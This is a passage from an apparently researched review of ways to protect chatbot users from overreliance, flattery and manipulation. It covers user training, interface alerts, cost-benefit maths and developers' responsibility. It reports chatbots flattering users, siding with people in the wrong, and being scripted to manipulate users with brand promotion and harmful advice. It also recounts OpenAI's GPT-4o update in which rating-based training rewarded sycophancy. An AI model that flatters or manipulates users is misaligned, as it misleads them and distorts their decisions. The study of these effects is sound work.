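A user can also think about the problem before reading the chatbot's answer, to keep it from shaping their own. Cognitive forcing builds this step into the interface. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgments.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing to AI advice before ChatGPT existed. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it misidentified the highest-carbohydrate ingredient a quarter of the time.

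Some participants saw the suggestion immediately, in some cases with a note about the AI's confidence. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button if they wanted it. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

| Result | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
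|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing reduced overreliance when choosing the ingredient by 16 percentage points, but participants still did much worse on these questions than those who had no AI to mislead them. On the complete decision, which included choosing a replacement, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, which was not a significant change.

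Forcing did not improve performance overall either, because it seems to have made people slightly worse when the AI was right. The AI was right on three quarters of the questions. Based on the averages in the bottom row, people found the right ingredient on about 72% of those questions when they saw its suggestion immediately, and about 67% with forcing. A gain of 19 points on a quarter of the questions roughly cancels out a loss of 5 points on the rest. Forcing would have improved overall performance if the AI had made more mistakes.

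Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study found forcing more complex than AI help without it (2.95 compared with 2.64 out of 5). But they weren't significantly less willing to use the forcing designs often (3.62 compared with 3.78), and they preferred either kind of AI help to none. The study is often cited for showing that people dislike forcing, which these ratings only partly support. The evidence of a conflict between what users like and what protects them comes mainly from correlations. People who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong, so a developer who chose the most popular design might protect users less.

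Forcing also helped people who enjoy mental effort more than those who enjoy it less. When the AI was wrong, the share of fully correct decisions rose from 2% to 11% in the first group, while the rise from 3% to 6% in the second was not statistically significant. Both groups, however, improved at finding the right ingredient.

Chatbot users often have to judge a long draft or plan, and which forcing question they are asked seems to matter. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, studied 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. Before seeing the draft, some had to identify assumptions behind the AI's plan for it, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some did both. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Doing both was no better than looking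 for assumptions alone, and may have been worse. Yet participants found the question about changing a step more helpful, so their opinions would again have been a poor guide to choosing a design.

### Looking for sources and contradictions

Users who know nothing about the subject benefit less from thinking first and need something to check. In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions, each with a prepared answer from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

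| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

(The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, which is why wrong answers often seemed more convincing than right ones.)

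Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. They seem to have helped people judge the answers rather than made them more distrustful overall, though even with sources people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong and had given sources, people who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. The links were also real and mostly accurate, which users can't assume of every chatbot.

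People also caught more mistakes when the explanation contradicted itself, as three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. This is weaker evidence than the result for sources because the contradictions occurred by chance in particular questions, which may have differed in other ways.

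Sources and contradictions mainly help users catch factual errors. To catch flattery, users could describe a quarrel from each side in separate conversations, as suggested earlier for students. Parikh's results suggest that many models would agree with the user both times, but researchers don't yet know whether users would run this test and act on the result.

### Alerts during the conversation

All these methods require users to remember to do something. An alert can remind them when they need it, unlike a label that stays on the screen throughout. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) describes such a tool, an animated dog that sits beside a chat. A separate language model checks each exchange, and when a reply looks manipulative, the dog barks, names the suspected tactic and asks the user to reconsider.

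The researchers tested it on 150 Americans, who used a chatbot based on GPT-4o to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. At ten points, the chatbot followed instructions to flatter the user, promote a brand, claim human experiences, slip in an unrequested topic or give harmful advice. After each of these, the user made a choice, and the researchers recorded how often people followed the chatbot's recommendation.

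The study had five groups of 30. Two groups got live alerts, and one of these had to type a reply to each alert before continuing. Two other groups learned about the five tactics in advance, and one of these also wrote an example of a manipulative message, an exercise borrowed from inoculation. The last column is calculated from the reported averages and spreads, without correcting for multiple comparisons.

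| Group | Followed the recommendation | Reduction, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 71.7% | | |
| Live alert | 53.7% | 18.0 | 8 to 28 |
| Live alert with written reply | 63.0% | 8.7 | −1 to 18 |
| Advance briefing | 60.0% | 11.7 | 2 to 21 |
| Advance briefing with writing exercise | 59.3% | 12.4 | 2 to 23 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, only the simple live alert had a significant effect (p = .004). In one choice, the chatbot promoted a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. Half of the unprotected group chose it, compared with 13% of the group with simple alerts.

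However, groups of 30 are too small to show that the other methods failed. The effects of both briefings were fairly close to significant (p = .073), and their estimated benefits are about two thirds as large as the alert's. The simple alert also didn't do significantly better than the alert with a written reply (p = .194). The experiment shows that an alert can work, but not that it works better than a briefing or that writing a reply makes it worse.

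Poonsiriwong and colleagues had predicted that requiring a written reply would strengthen the alert, so the result is still disappointing for cognitive forcing. They suggest that writing may distract participants from the chatbot's message, but they did not measure attention. Participants could also type anything, so some may have typed a word or two just to dismiss the dog. The researchers also cite a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations.

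Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged any of the scripted messages. This may be partly because flagging did nothing for the user, particularly when an alert had already warned them about the message. The simple alert changed people's choices but did not significantly increase flagging or their awareness of manipulation afterwards. In the experiment with banners about flattery, by contrast, the labels changed opinions of the chatbot but had no clear effect on what people intended to do.

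The people with alerts may also have become more reluctant to accept any suggestion. The compliance measure covers only choices that followed a manipulative message, and some of those messages contained harmless suggestions. For example, a compliment followed by a reasonable idea for the trip counts as manipulation, but the user may lose out by rejecting the idea. The conversations also included choices after neutral messages, and if people with alerts accepted those suggestions as often as everyone else, that would be good evidence of discernment.

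Alerts are also less useful when the detector makes mistakes. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose the best of nine models, which matched the script 92% of the time in preliminary tests but about 80% during the experiment. In the group with simple alerts, it missed on average 1.3 of the ten scripted manipulations per person and raised 4.1 alerts at other points. About a third of its alerts were therefore false alarms according to the script, although a few may have caught unplanned manipulation.

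Detection was easier in the study than it would be in ordinary use, because the detector looked for five known tactics that the researchers had planted. A chatbot that persuades by listing many true facts on one side might not trigger it. People also used the dog for less than an hour and made no real purchases. After weeks of false alarms, they might start to ignore its warnings.

### What users can carry to any chatbot

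With any chatbot, users can word questions neutrally, write down their own answer first, open sources, and ask again from the opposing side. People often miss flattery, and these habits don't require them to notice it. One participant in Bo and colleagues' study, who had come to rely too heavily on the more sycophantic chatbot, blamed the wording of the request: "I didn't ask for alternative ideas so it didn't give me any." A user who always asks for alternatives would get them even if they didn't suspect a problem.

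Some users have devised their own methods. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who changed its standing instructions, gave it a more critical persona or switched to another AI system. Users could also automate the rewriting that Dubois and colleagues tested by adding it to their standing instructions, since the simpler version only told the chatbot to restate the input as a question before answering. They would have to set this up once for each chatbot. The chatbot would also still see the original wording, which made the rewriting less effective in the tests.

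Users can take a habit to any chatbot, but keeping it up is harder. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study thought first because the interface gave them no alternative or made them click to see the AI's suggestion. A user at home can read the chatbot's answer immediately, and checking it takes time. Nobody has shown that people who learn to write down their own answer first still do so a month later. Of the studies covered here, Koyuturk and colleagues' trial comes closest to testing prompting habits that can be taught, and it found no improvement in people's decisions even on the same day.

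A chatbot's developer could build in enforced delays or live alerts, but a developer that profits from flattery or sponsored recommendations has little reason to make its own product warn users. Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore kept their detector separate from the chatbot. They propose running it on the user's own device because it has to read every message, but their prototype ran on the researchers' server and worked only with their own test chatbot.

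## What scepticism costs the user

A user who learns to doubt chatbots will reject some bad answers but also some good ones, and will spend time telling them apart. Whether this helps overall depends mostly on how often the chatbot is right.

### The break-even condition

Suppose a share $p$ of a chatbot's answers are right. Training lowers a user's acceptance rate by $W$ for wrong answers and by $R$ for right ones. Let $L_W$ be the loss from accepting a wrong answer instead of rejecting it, and $L_R$ the loss from rejecting a right answer instead of accepting it.

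For any one answer, there is a $(1-p)W$ chance that training saves the user from a wrong answer, which is worth $L_W$. There is a $pR$ chance that training makes them throw away a right one, which costs $L_R$. Training helps only if

$$(1-p)\,W\,L_W > p\,R\,L_R.$$

If both mistakes are equally costly, $W/R$ has to exceed $p/(1-p)$, which rises steeply as chatbots improve.

| Share of answers that are right | $W$ must be more than |
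|---|---|
| 50% | $R$ |
| 80% | 4 times $R$ |
| 90% | 9 times $R$ |
| 95% | 19 times $R$ |
| 99% | 99 times $R$ |

The value of $W$ also can't exceed the share of wrong answers that users accepted before training. If untrained users accept 60% of wrong answers, a lesson that taught them to catch every one would have a $W$ of 60 points. With a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, even this lesson would do more harm than good if it also made users reject an extra 3.2% of right answers.

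A lesson that helps people reject wrong answers without making them reject more right ones is useful however accurate the AI is. This may be achievable. Puppart and Aru cite a 2024 experiment by Bo and colleagues in which reminders to verify an AI's answers reduced both overreliance and underreliance.

Whether a lesson in scepticism helps can depend on how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one. Suppose a lesson makes someone reject an extra 20% of the wrong answers and an extra 5% of the right ones, and the chatbot is right 95% of the time. The lesson then helps only if accepting a wrong answer is nearly five times as bad as rejecting a right one. It probably isn't when the question is how long to boil an egg. But when the question is whether two medicines are safe together, accepting a wrong answer could put the user in hospital, while rejecting a right one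 might mean a phone call to a pharmacist.

Doubt isn't always safer when the stakes are high. If a chatbot correctly tells someone that their chest pain needs an ambulance, rejecting the advice is dangerous. Users therefore need to consider what they will do if they reject an answer, as well as how serious the subject is.

### Tests in which half the answers are wrong

Researchers who study overreliance need many wrong answers, so Puppart and Aru made half of theirs wrong, as did Kim and colleagues. When half the answers are wrong, training helps whenever $W$ is larger than $R$, that is, whenever it widens the gap between people's acceptance of right and wrong answers. With a more accurate chatbot, training can widen this gap and still leave people worse off.

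Suppose a lesson makes people reject an extra 20% of wrong answers and an extra 10% of right ones. They would make 5 more good decisions per 100 if half the answers were wrong, but 8.5 fewer if only 5% were wrong.

This calculation assumes that $W$ and $R$ stay the same when the chatbot's accuracy changes. They may change, because people who see that a chatbot is usually right may become less sceptical, as some of the Berlin students did. Researchers could test this by giving the same lesson to people who use chatbots that differ in accuracy.

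News has a similar imbalance. People in experiments accept about 60% of true news and 30% of fake news, according to Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Estimation of the acceptance rate of fake news and reliable information*. Digital Content Next's *Getting consumers to trust quality information is critical* (2022) summarises a simulation by the same three researchers. Even when 10% of the news was misinformation, raising acceptance of reliable news by 3 points did more good than reducing acceptance of misinformation to zero. In a simple count, the two are almost equal. Out of 100 stories, accepting 3% more of the 90 true ones gives 2.7 better judgments, and no longer accepting 30% of the 10 false ones gives 3.0. Still, it is striking that such a small increase in acceptance of true news can match rejecting all fake news.

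The case for scepticism is stronger with flattery, because chatbots give undeserved approval far more often than they get a capital city wrong. In the test by Cheng and colleagues, models sided with 51% of the posters whom a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong. To illustrate with two invented figures, suppose that half of the people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel are in the wrong, and that it sides with 90% of the others. About 36% of its approvals are then undeserved, and a lesson in doubting them is worthwhile if $W$ is more than about 1.8 times $R$. The value of a lesson therefore depends on the chatbot's accuracy on the kind of question the user is asking. A lesson that made people doubt praise but not dates would be worthwhile at a much lower ratio of $W$ to $R$ than one that made them doubt everything.

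### What the Estonian figures imply

Puppart and Aru's trial with a four-minute text is one of the few to report both kinds of mistake, accepting wrong suggestions and rejecting right ones. The text reduced pupils' acceptance of ChatGPT's wrong suggestions by 7.2 percentage points ($W$) and of its right suggestions by 17.7 points ($R$).

| Share of ChatGPT's answers that are right | Change in good decisions per 100 | How many times worse a wrong acceptance must be for the lesson to pay |
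|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the trial | −5.3 | 2.5 |
| 80% | −12.7 | 10 |
| 95% | −16.5 | 47 |

With equal losses, the lesson would help only users of a chatbot that was right less than 29% of the time.

These results assume that the trial measured $W$ and $R$ accurately, but it had only 36 pupils and the estimate of $W$ is not statistically significant. If $W$ and $R$ were both at the favourable ends of their 95% confidence intervals (27 and 2.4 points respectively), the lesson would help with any chatbot that was right less than about 92% of the time. The table also assumes that pupils would behave the same way with a more accurate chatbot, and that everyone who ignores a right suggestion ends up with a wrong answer. The trial's scoring guaranteed that outcome, but a pupil doing homework could still work out the right answer alone.

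The figures show that extra rejections of right answers can easily outweigh a small fall in overreliance, but not that AI-literacy lessons are harmful.

### The price of checking

A user who checks an answer instead of simply rejecting it can avoid both mistakes, but has to pay in time. Suppose someone gets $N$ answers a day and checks $n$ of them, that each check takes $t$ minutes, and that a minute is worth $v$. Training then pays only if

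$$N\left[(1-p)\,W\,L_W - p\,R\,L_R\right] > n\,t\,v.$$

The Estonian pupils took about 1.6 minutes to decide whether to use each of ChatGPT's suggestions, which can serve as a rough estimate of how long a quick check takes. Checking a legal or medical claim properly would take longer. The table applies this estimate to a hypothetical user who gets 20 answers a day, one of which is wrong, and whose checks always find the error.

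| What the user checks | Minutes a day | Wrong answers found a day | Minutes per wrong answer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 answers | 32 | 1 | 32 |
| Five answers at random | 8 | 0.25 | 32 |
| The five riskiest, which contain 60% of the errors | 8 | 0.6 | 13 |

It is reasonable to spend half an hour catching a wrong tax deadline, but absurd to spend that long catching a wrong film date. Users who check fewer answers at random save time overall, but each error they find still takes as long to find on average. They can reduce that time only if they know where errors are likely to be.

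*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on how people deal with false AI answers and reached a compatible conclusion. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. For example, telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, and in one study they helped people find errors and rely on the AI appropriately in three kinds of task. Links to sources also helped, probably because they make checking easier.

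The review also describes an intervention that made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of specific AI-generated misinformation. $W$ was therefore close to zero, and if people also used good answers less, there would have been no benefit to offset that loss.

Real checks also fail more often than the table assumes. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish trying to verify an answer from succeeding, and the Berlin students who opened every gauge and still accepted a wrong diagnosis are an example of the difference. In the Estonian trial, pupils who took longer over wrong suggestions accepted fewer of them (a correlation of −0.41), but those who took longer over right suggestions ignored more of them (0.35). Slower pupils seem to have rejected more suggestions of both kinds, although they may have differed from faster pupils in other ways. The lesson didn't make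 pupils slower, as they averaged 1.56 minutes per decision, compared with 1.64 in the control group.

### Doubt that spreads to true information

Scepticism can also spread from the claims a lesson is about to other, true ones. The best measurements come from research on news.

In 2022, researchers showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong two mock Facebook posts containing a fact-check, media-literacy tips or news about misinformation. A control group saw none of these. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true statements and two false ones on a four-point scale. The table shows the American results relative to the control group.

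| What people saw | Fall in belief in false statements | Fall in belief in true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check that stressed who had made the claim | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Fact-check that stressed the claim itself | 0.37 | Not significant |
| Tips for spotting misinformation | 0.14 | Not significant |
| Tips for spotting biased news | Not significant | 0.10 |
| News about misinformation | 0.14 | 0.13 |
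| News about misinformation that added how rare it is | 0.27 | 0.13 |

In the United States and Poland, four of the six interventions made people more doubtful of true statements, while in Hong Kong none had a significant effect. The tips for spotting misinformation, which are probably the closest to a lesson about AI errors, did not significantly reduce belief in true statements in any of the three places. But a lesson about one-sided chatbots would have more in common with the tips for spotting bias, which reduced belief in true statements in the United States and Poland without significantly reducing belief in false ones.

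A warning alone can make people trust true information less. *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect* (2023) reports an experiment in which 1,305 Americans read one of several short articles and then rated the credibility of four true headlines from 0 to 100. People who had read that misinformation was everywhere rated the headlines as less credible than people who had read about the restoration of a painting. The difference was probably at least around four points, since a smaller one would not have been statistically significant with about 260 people per group and this much variation in the ratings. A fact-check of a specific false article had no such effect.

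This experiment used only true headlines, partly because people mostly see accurate news. It therefore measured how much more the warned group rejected true headlines, but couldn't show whether that group would also have rejected more false ones. Trials that use only manipulative messages have the opposite problem.

Defenders of these interventions can reply that discernment may improve even if belief in true information falls. The course in Bihar improved discernment, as did the inoculation lessons that Simchon and colleagues analysed. In the three-country experiments, both kinds of fact-check improved it in the United States.

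But better discernment doesn't always meet the break-even condition. The fact-check that stressed the speaker reduced belief in false statements about 3.3 times as much as belief in true ones. If losing a point of belief in a true statement does as much harm as losing a point of belief in a false one does good, the fact-check is worthwhile only where more than about 23% of statements are false. *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect* cites research estimating that false information makes up less than 1% of what people see in the news.

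These effects are small and may not last, which is the best argument against worrying too much about them. When the researchers questioned their American participants again a week later, both the benefits and the side effects had disappeared. Frequent reminders might preserve the benefits, but presumably the side effects too.

Teaching people what they can trust might avoid the problem. Hoes (2026), in slides for a talk on misinformation, proposes directing people's attention to good content instead of away from harmful content. Puppart and Aru similarly suggest that AI lessons should describe the tasks on which a chatbot is reliable and does much better than people. Neither source reports a test of its proposal on chatbot users.

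### Losing persuasion that does people good

A chatbot can also talk people out of a false belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group talked to the chatbot about something else.

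In the first of two experiments, belief in the theory, measured on a 100-point scale, fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group, and 27.4% of people ended up below the midpoint, compared with 2.4% of the control group. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. The effect showed no sign of fading after two months. Costello and colleagues corrected their data in September 2026, reducing the number of people in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044, but the overall fall in belief is still about 20%. *Just the facts* reports a further experiment with 1,297 people, in which the effect persisted under most of the changes the researchers made to the conversation.

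The researchers had instructed this chatbot to "very effectively persuade" people. Orchinik and Rand's warning that someone can prompt a chatbot to persuade would have been accurate here, but a user who acted on the warning might have kept a false belief.

Nobody has yet tested that warning on a chatbot that corrects conspiracy theories, and Orchinik and Rand list effects on socially beneficial persuasion as a question for future work. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI less changed their minds less, but even among those with minimal trust, the estimated fall in belief ranged from 6.7 to 13.6 points. If a warning only lowered people's trust, they would probably still get much of the benefit, although people who already distrust AI may differ from those made distrustful by a warning.

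In the closest direct test, an experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, telling people that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it 28% less effective at correcting economic misconceptions. A shorter warning, without the details about Sam Altman, made it 23% less effective (95% confidence interval 9% to 35%). The longer warning also made people less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again, by 0.20 standard deviations, so they might miss later corrections too.

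Another group read a milder message that AI systems can be biased and that people should treat them as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". This message is much closer to what a sensible course would teach, and it had almost no effect on the correction. The estimated loss is 2%, and the confidence interval rules out losses of more than about 17%. The experiment didn't include a chatbot arguing for something false, so the milder message may have been harmless only because it had no effect on users.

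If a warning weakens all persuasion equally, making it stronger doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that persuasive chatbots do harm worth $H$ and good worth $B$, and a warning removes a share $k$ of both. The net gain is

$$kH - kB = k(H - B).$$

The warning is worth giving only if $H$ is larger than $B$, whatever the value of $k$. Strengthening the warning increases its net benefit when $H$ is larger, but also its net harm when $B$ is larger. Nobody has good estimates of $H$ or $B$ for chatbots in ordinary use.

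On many political questions, it isn't clear whether being persuaded harms or benefits the user. Orchinik and Rand note that the issues they used typically have reasonably compelling arguments on both sides. If a warning keeps good arguments from changing someone's mind about the minimum wage, that person hasn't necessarily benefited.

Disclosure can also put honest persuaders at a disadvantage. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that revealing a chatbot's instructions halved its influence and made people rate it about 5 points colder. A health service that announced that its chatbot would encourage vaccination might lose influence and seem colder, while a dishonest campaign that disclosed nothing would avoid both effects.

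### Feeling protected

Training could also backfire if it made people feel safe enough to take more risks. Suppose a course reduces the share of wrong answers that someone accepts from 60% to 45%. If the course also reassures them enough to ask a third more questions, they will accept as many wrong answers as before.

So far this is only an argument, since none of the trials covered here counted how many risky questions people asked a chatbot in the weeks after training. The Australian health animation had the opposite effect on people's intentions, making them less willing to ask ChatGPT higher-risk questions.

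There is stronger evidence that people can feel better informed without acting more carefully. The Estonian pupils thought the lesson had taught them to use ChatGPT wisely, but they spent no more time on their decisions. However, they were no more confident in their answers, so the lesson doesn't seem to have made them complacent.

Features meant to help users judge an answer can also reassure them. Blanchard and colleagues point out that explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment made people think the answers were better, ask fewer follow-up questions and become more likely to accept wrong answers. An alert such as the barking dog could also mislead people when it stays silent. It missed more than one in ten of the scripted manipulations, and a user who came to rely on it might assume that a reply was safe because the dog hadn't barked, much as the Berlin students took a silent alarm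 to mean that nothing was broken. Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment was too short to show whether this happens.

### Who can afford to doubt

Anyone who rejects a chatbot's answer has to find another. Suppose a user can reach the right answer alone with probability $a$. Rejecting a wrong answer then helps only with probability $a$, and rejecting a right one does harm only with probability $1-a$. With equal losses, training pays if

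$$(1-p)\,W\,a > p\,R\,(1-a).$$

Estonian pupils who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer 32% of the time. If $a$ is 0.32, and $W$ and $R$ are as in that trial, the lesson pays only when the chatbot is right less than 16% of the time. For an expert who would be right 90% of the time alone, the same lesson pays with any chatbot that is right less than 79% of the time. Scepticism therefore costs least for people who have least need of the chatbot. (Experts and novices might also respond differently to the lesson, which this calculation ignores.)

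The limited evidence on unequal effects partly supports this. Zhou and colleagues' cards about AI risks lowered trust most among people who knew least about AI. Cognitive forcing was more effective for people who enjoy mental effort. *Striking the balance between fake and real*, a study of warnings about misinformation, found no overall effect on discernment. Whether the warnings reduced belief in misinformation or in accurate information depended on how much people trusted the media beforehand. A course that teaches everyone the same scepticism may therefore help people who trust too much while harming people who already trust too little. However, DiGiuseppe and Robison found no sign that the damage from their bias warnings depended on people's trust in AI or their self-rated knowledge of the topic.

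The burden of scepticism probably depends at least as much on users' free time and access to other advice as on their knowledge. The trials provide little evidence on this, because participants had a set task, a fixed payment and usually no other source of help. Half an hour of checking a day is a nuisance to someone with a flexible office job and may be impossible for someone with two jobs and small children. A patient with a family doctor loses little by distrusting a chatbot's advice about a rash, but one who would have to wait three weeks or pay for an appointment may end up with no advice at all.

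## Who should carry the burden of protection

Doubting a chatbot takes time, and it is hardest for people who have little time and nobody else to ask. Developers could spare users some of this work by building chatbots that flatter less, and governments could require them to. But there is a serious argument for relying on user education.

### The argument for educating users

The argument has four premises.

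1. Users take their scepticism to every chatbot, including those that fraudsters run and those that no regulator can reach.
2. Education respects autonomy, because people still choose which chatbot to use and what to believe.
3. Education costs developers little, and it can start before anyone passes a law or retrains a model.
4. Educated users make better decisions.

The first premise is the strongest. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and instruct it to sell a fake investment. A rule that binds OpenAI doesn't apply to that chatbot. However, a lesson may not transfer as easily as the premise assumes. The Berlin students who had seen an aid miss faults were no better than the others at catching its wrong diagnosis.

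Respect for users' autonomy is a stronger argument against limiting persuasion than against limiting flattery. A ban on political argument by chatbots would stop people from hearing arguments they might want to hear. Removing undeserved agreement usually gives users more information, and a developer could still offer an encouraging style to adults who ask for one. Developers already decide how agreeable a chatbot is when they train it, so leaving the product unchanged would not give users that choice.

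Training users costs developers little, largely because users supply the time. If each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users spent one extra minute a week checking its replies, the total would be nearly 17 million hours a week, equal to the work of more than 400,000 full-time employees. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. When a developer can fix a fault once for everyone, the user is unlikely to be the one who can avoid the harm most cheaply.

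The argument fails without the fourth premise, and the trials of warnings give that premise only modest support. These trials also mostly tested people within minutes of warning them. Computer security has a much longer record of training people and then observing what they do at work.

### Lessons from computer security

Users have ignored security advice for decades. They choose weak passwords and click past warnings. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that this is usually rational. Suppose a fraction $p$ of users suffer harm $H$ from some attack each year, and a piece of advice lowers that fraction by $\Delta p$. Following the advice is worthwhile only if

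$$\text{cost of following it} < \Delta p \cdot H.$$

For example, an attack might affect 1% of users a year and make each victim lose ten hours. Advice that prevented every case would save the average user six minutes a year, so following it should take no more than about one second a day.

Herley applied this to phishing, in which criminals impersonate a trusted organisation to steal passwords or other information. Phishing cost Americans an estimated $60 million a year, or 33 cents per online adult, which is less than three minutes' pay at the minimum wage. If everyone spent a minute a day inspecting web addresses, their time would be worth $15.9 billion a year at twice the minimum wage. Banks also refunded most victims, so users had even less to gain from checking.

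Herley thinks much of the advice is beneficial, but the people who give it treat users' attention as unlimited, and each new tip takes up more of it. AI courses could easily repeat this mistake by telling people to check every answer.

Users may gain more from guarding against flattery than against phishing, because flattery is more common and banks don't refund its victims. But some of the harm falls on other people. For example, when a chatbot convinces a user that they did nothing wrong to their sister, the user avoids an awkward apology and the sister doesn't get one. Someone who considered only their own interests would therefore make too little effort to guard against flattery, however well they understood the risk.

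A hospital has more reason than an individual to invest in training, because one employee's click can expose thousands of patients' records. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses an eight-month trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. The security team randomly assigned employees to five groups and sent each employee a fake phishing email roughly once a month. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page, which was either static or interactive and either general or specific to the email. Control group members who clicked saw an error message.

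Averaged over the ten emails in the trial, trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained employees (about 12.0% versus 13.8%). The choice of email mattered much more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. By the end of the trial, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

The hospital also required a yearly security course. Employees who had taken it recently clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier.

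Poor attention probably explains part of the weak effect. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive session had 19% lower odds of a later click than those who saw one and didn't finish. Ho and colleagues think the training caused part of this difference, because people who finished a static page did no better than those who didn't. But finishing an interactive session meant answering every question, so the people who finished may already have been more careful.

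The trial also counted only clicks on fake phishing emails, so it can't show whether trained employees got better at recognising phishing or just opened fewer links of every kind.

This precedent is discouraging for AI education, but not hopeless. A 1.7-point reduction across thousands of employees prevents some clicks, and a two-hour workshop would hold people's attention better than a page that appears when they are trying to do something else. But phishing should be one of the best cases for user training, since an employer can't make criminals write less convincing emails, whereas a chatbot's developer can change how its chatbot replies.

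### What developers control

Knowing about a system's fault may not protect people from it, as cars with driver assistance show. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how Tesla's president, testing Autopilot in 2016, became so absorbed in emails and calls that he drove past his exits, though he knew this was "not a recommended use". Soon afterwards, in the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot, the driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

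American regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role, and concluded that Autopilot's design did too little to keep drivers engaged. In 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that added alerts and could suspend the steering feature for inattentive drivers. It included written instructions, which drivers could easily ignore. Kahn and colleagues recommend standards for what users must understand, alongside changes in design and in how organisations use automation. Similarly, if a chatbot company can foresee that people will believe the chatbot's praise, it can't put all the blame on them for doing so.

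Developers also have a commercial reason to leave some flattery in, because people in experiments tended to rate flattering replies more highly. Training a model on users' approval therefore tends to reward flattery.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably more sycophantic. Users posted examples of it praising bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The company said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release.

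The episode supports both sides of the argument, because users' ratings helped cause the problem and their complaints helped end it. People can apparently notice extreme flattery, at least when they compare examples in public, even if they miss ordinary flattery in their own conversations.

OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies to under 6% of prompts designed to elicit them, compared with 14.5% for GPT-4o. Independent tests are less encouraging. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant improvement since 2024, and nearly all the models that Parikh tested still favoured whatever the user had already decided. These tests measured different things from OpenAI's, so the results don't conflict. A developer can remove excessive praise while its model still lists more arguments for whatever the user already wants.

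Researchers and policymakers have proposed auditing a model's behaviour before release. An audit for sycophancy could present the same dispute from each person's side and count how often the model backs whoever is telling the story. It would also need cases where the user is clearly right. Otherwise a developer could pass by making its model disagree with everyone, which would be the same mistake as teaching users to distrust everything.

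### Replacing the model or labelling it

No trial has randomly assigned people to use either a sycophantic chatbot with a label or a less sycophantic replacement. The closest results come from separate experiments.

| Change | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering chatbot replaced with a critical one (Cheng and colleagues) | Belief in being right | About 20% lower |
| Flattering chatbot replaced with a neutral one (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues) | Blaming the other person, after one conversation | No detectable change |
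| Very sycophantic chatbot replaced with an ordinary one (Conlon and Schwardmann) | Final choice | About 0.11 standard deviations away from the initial leaning |
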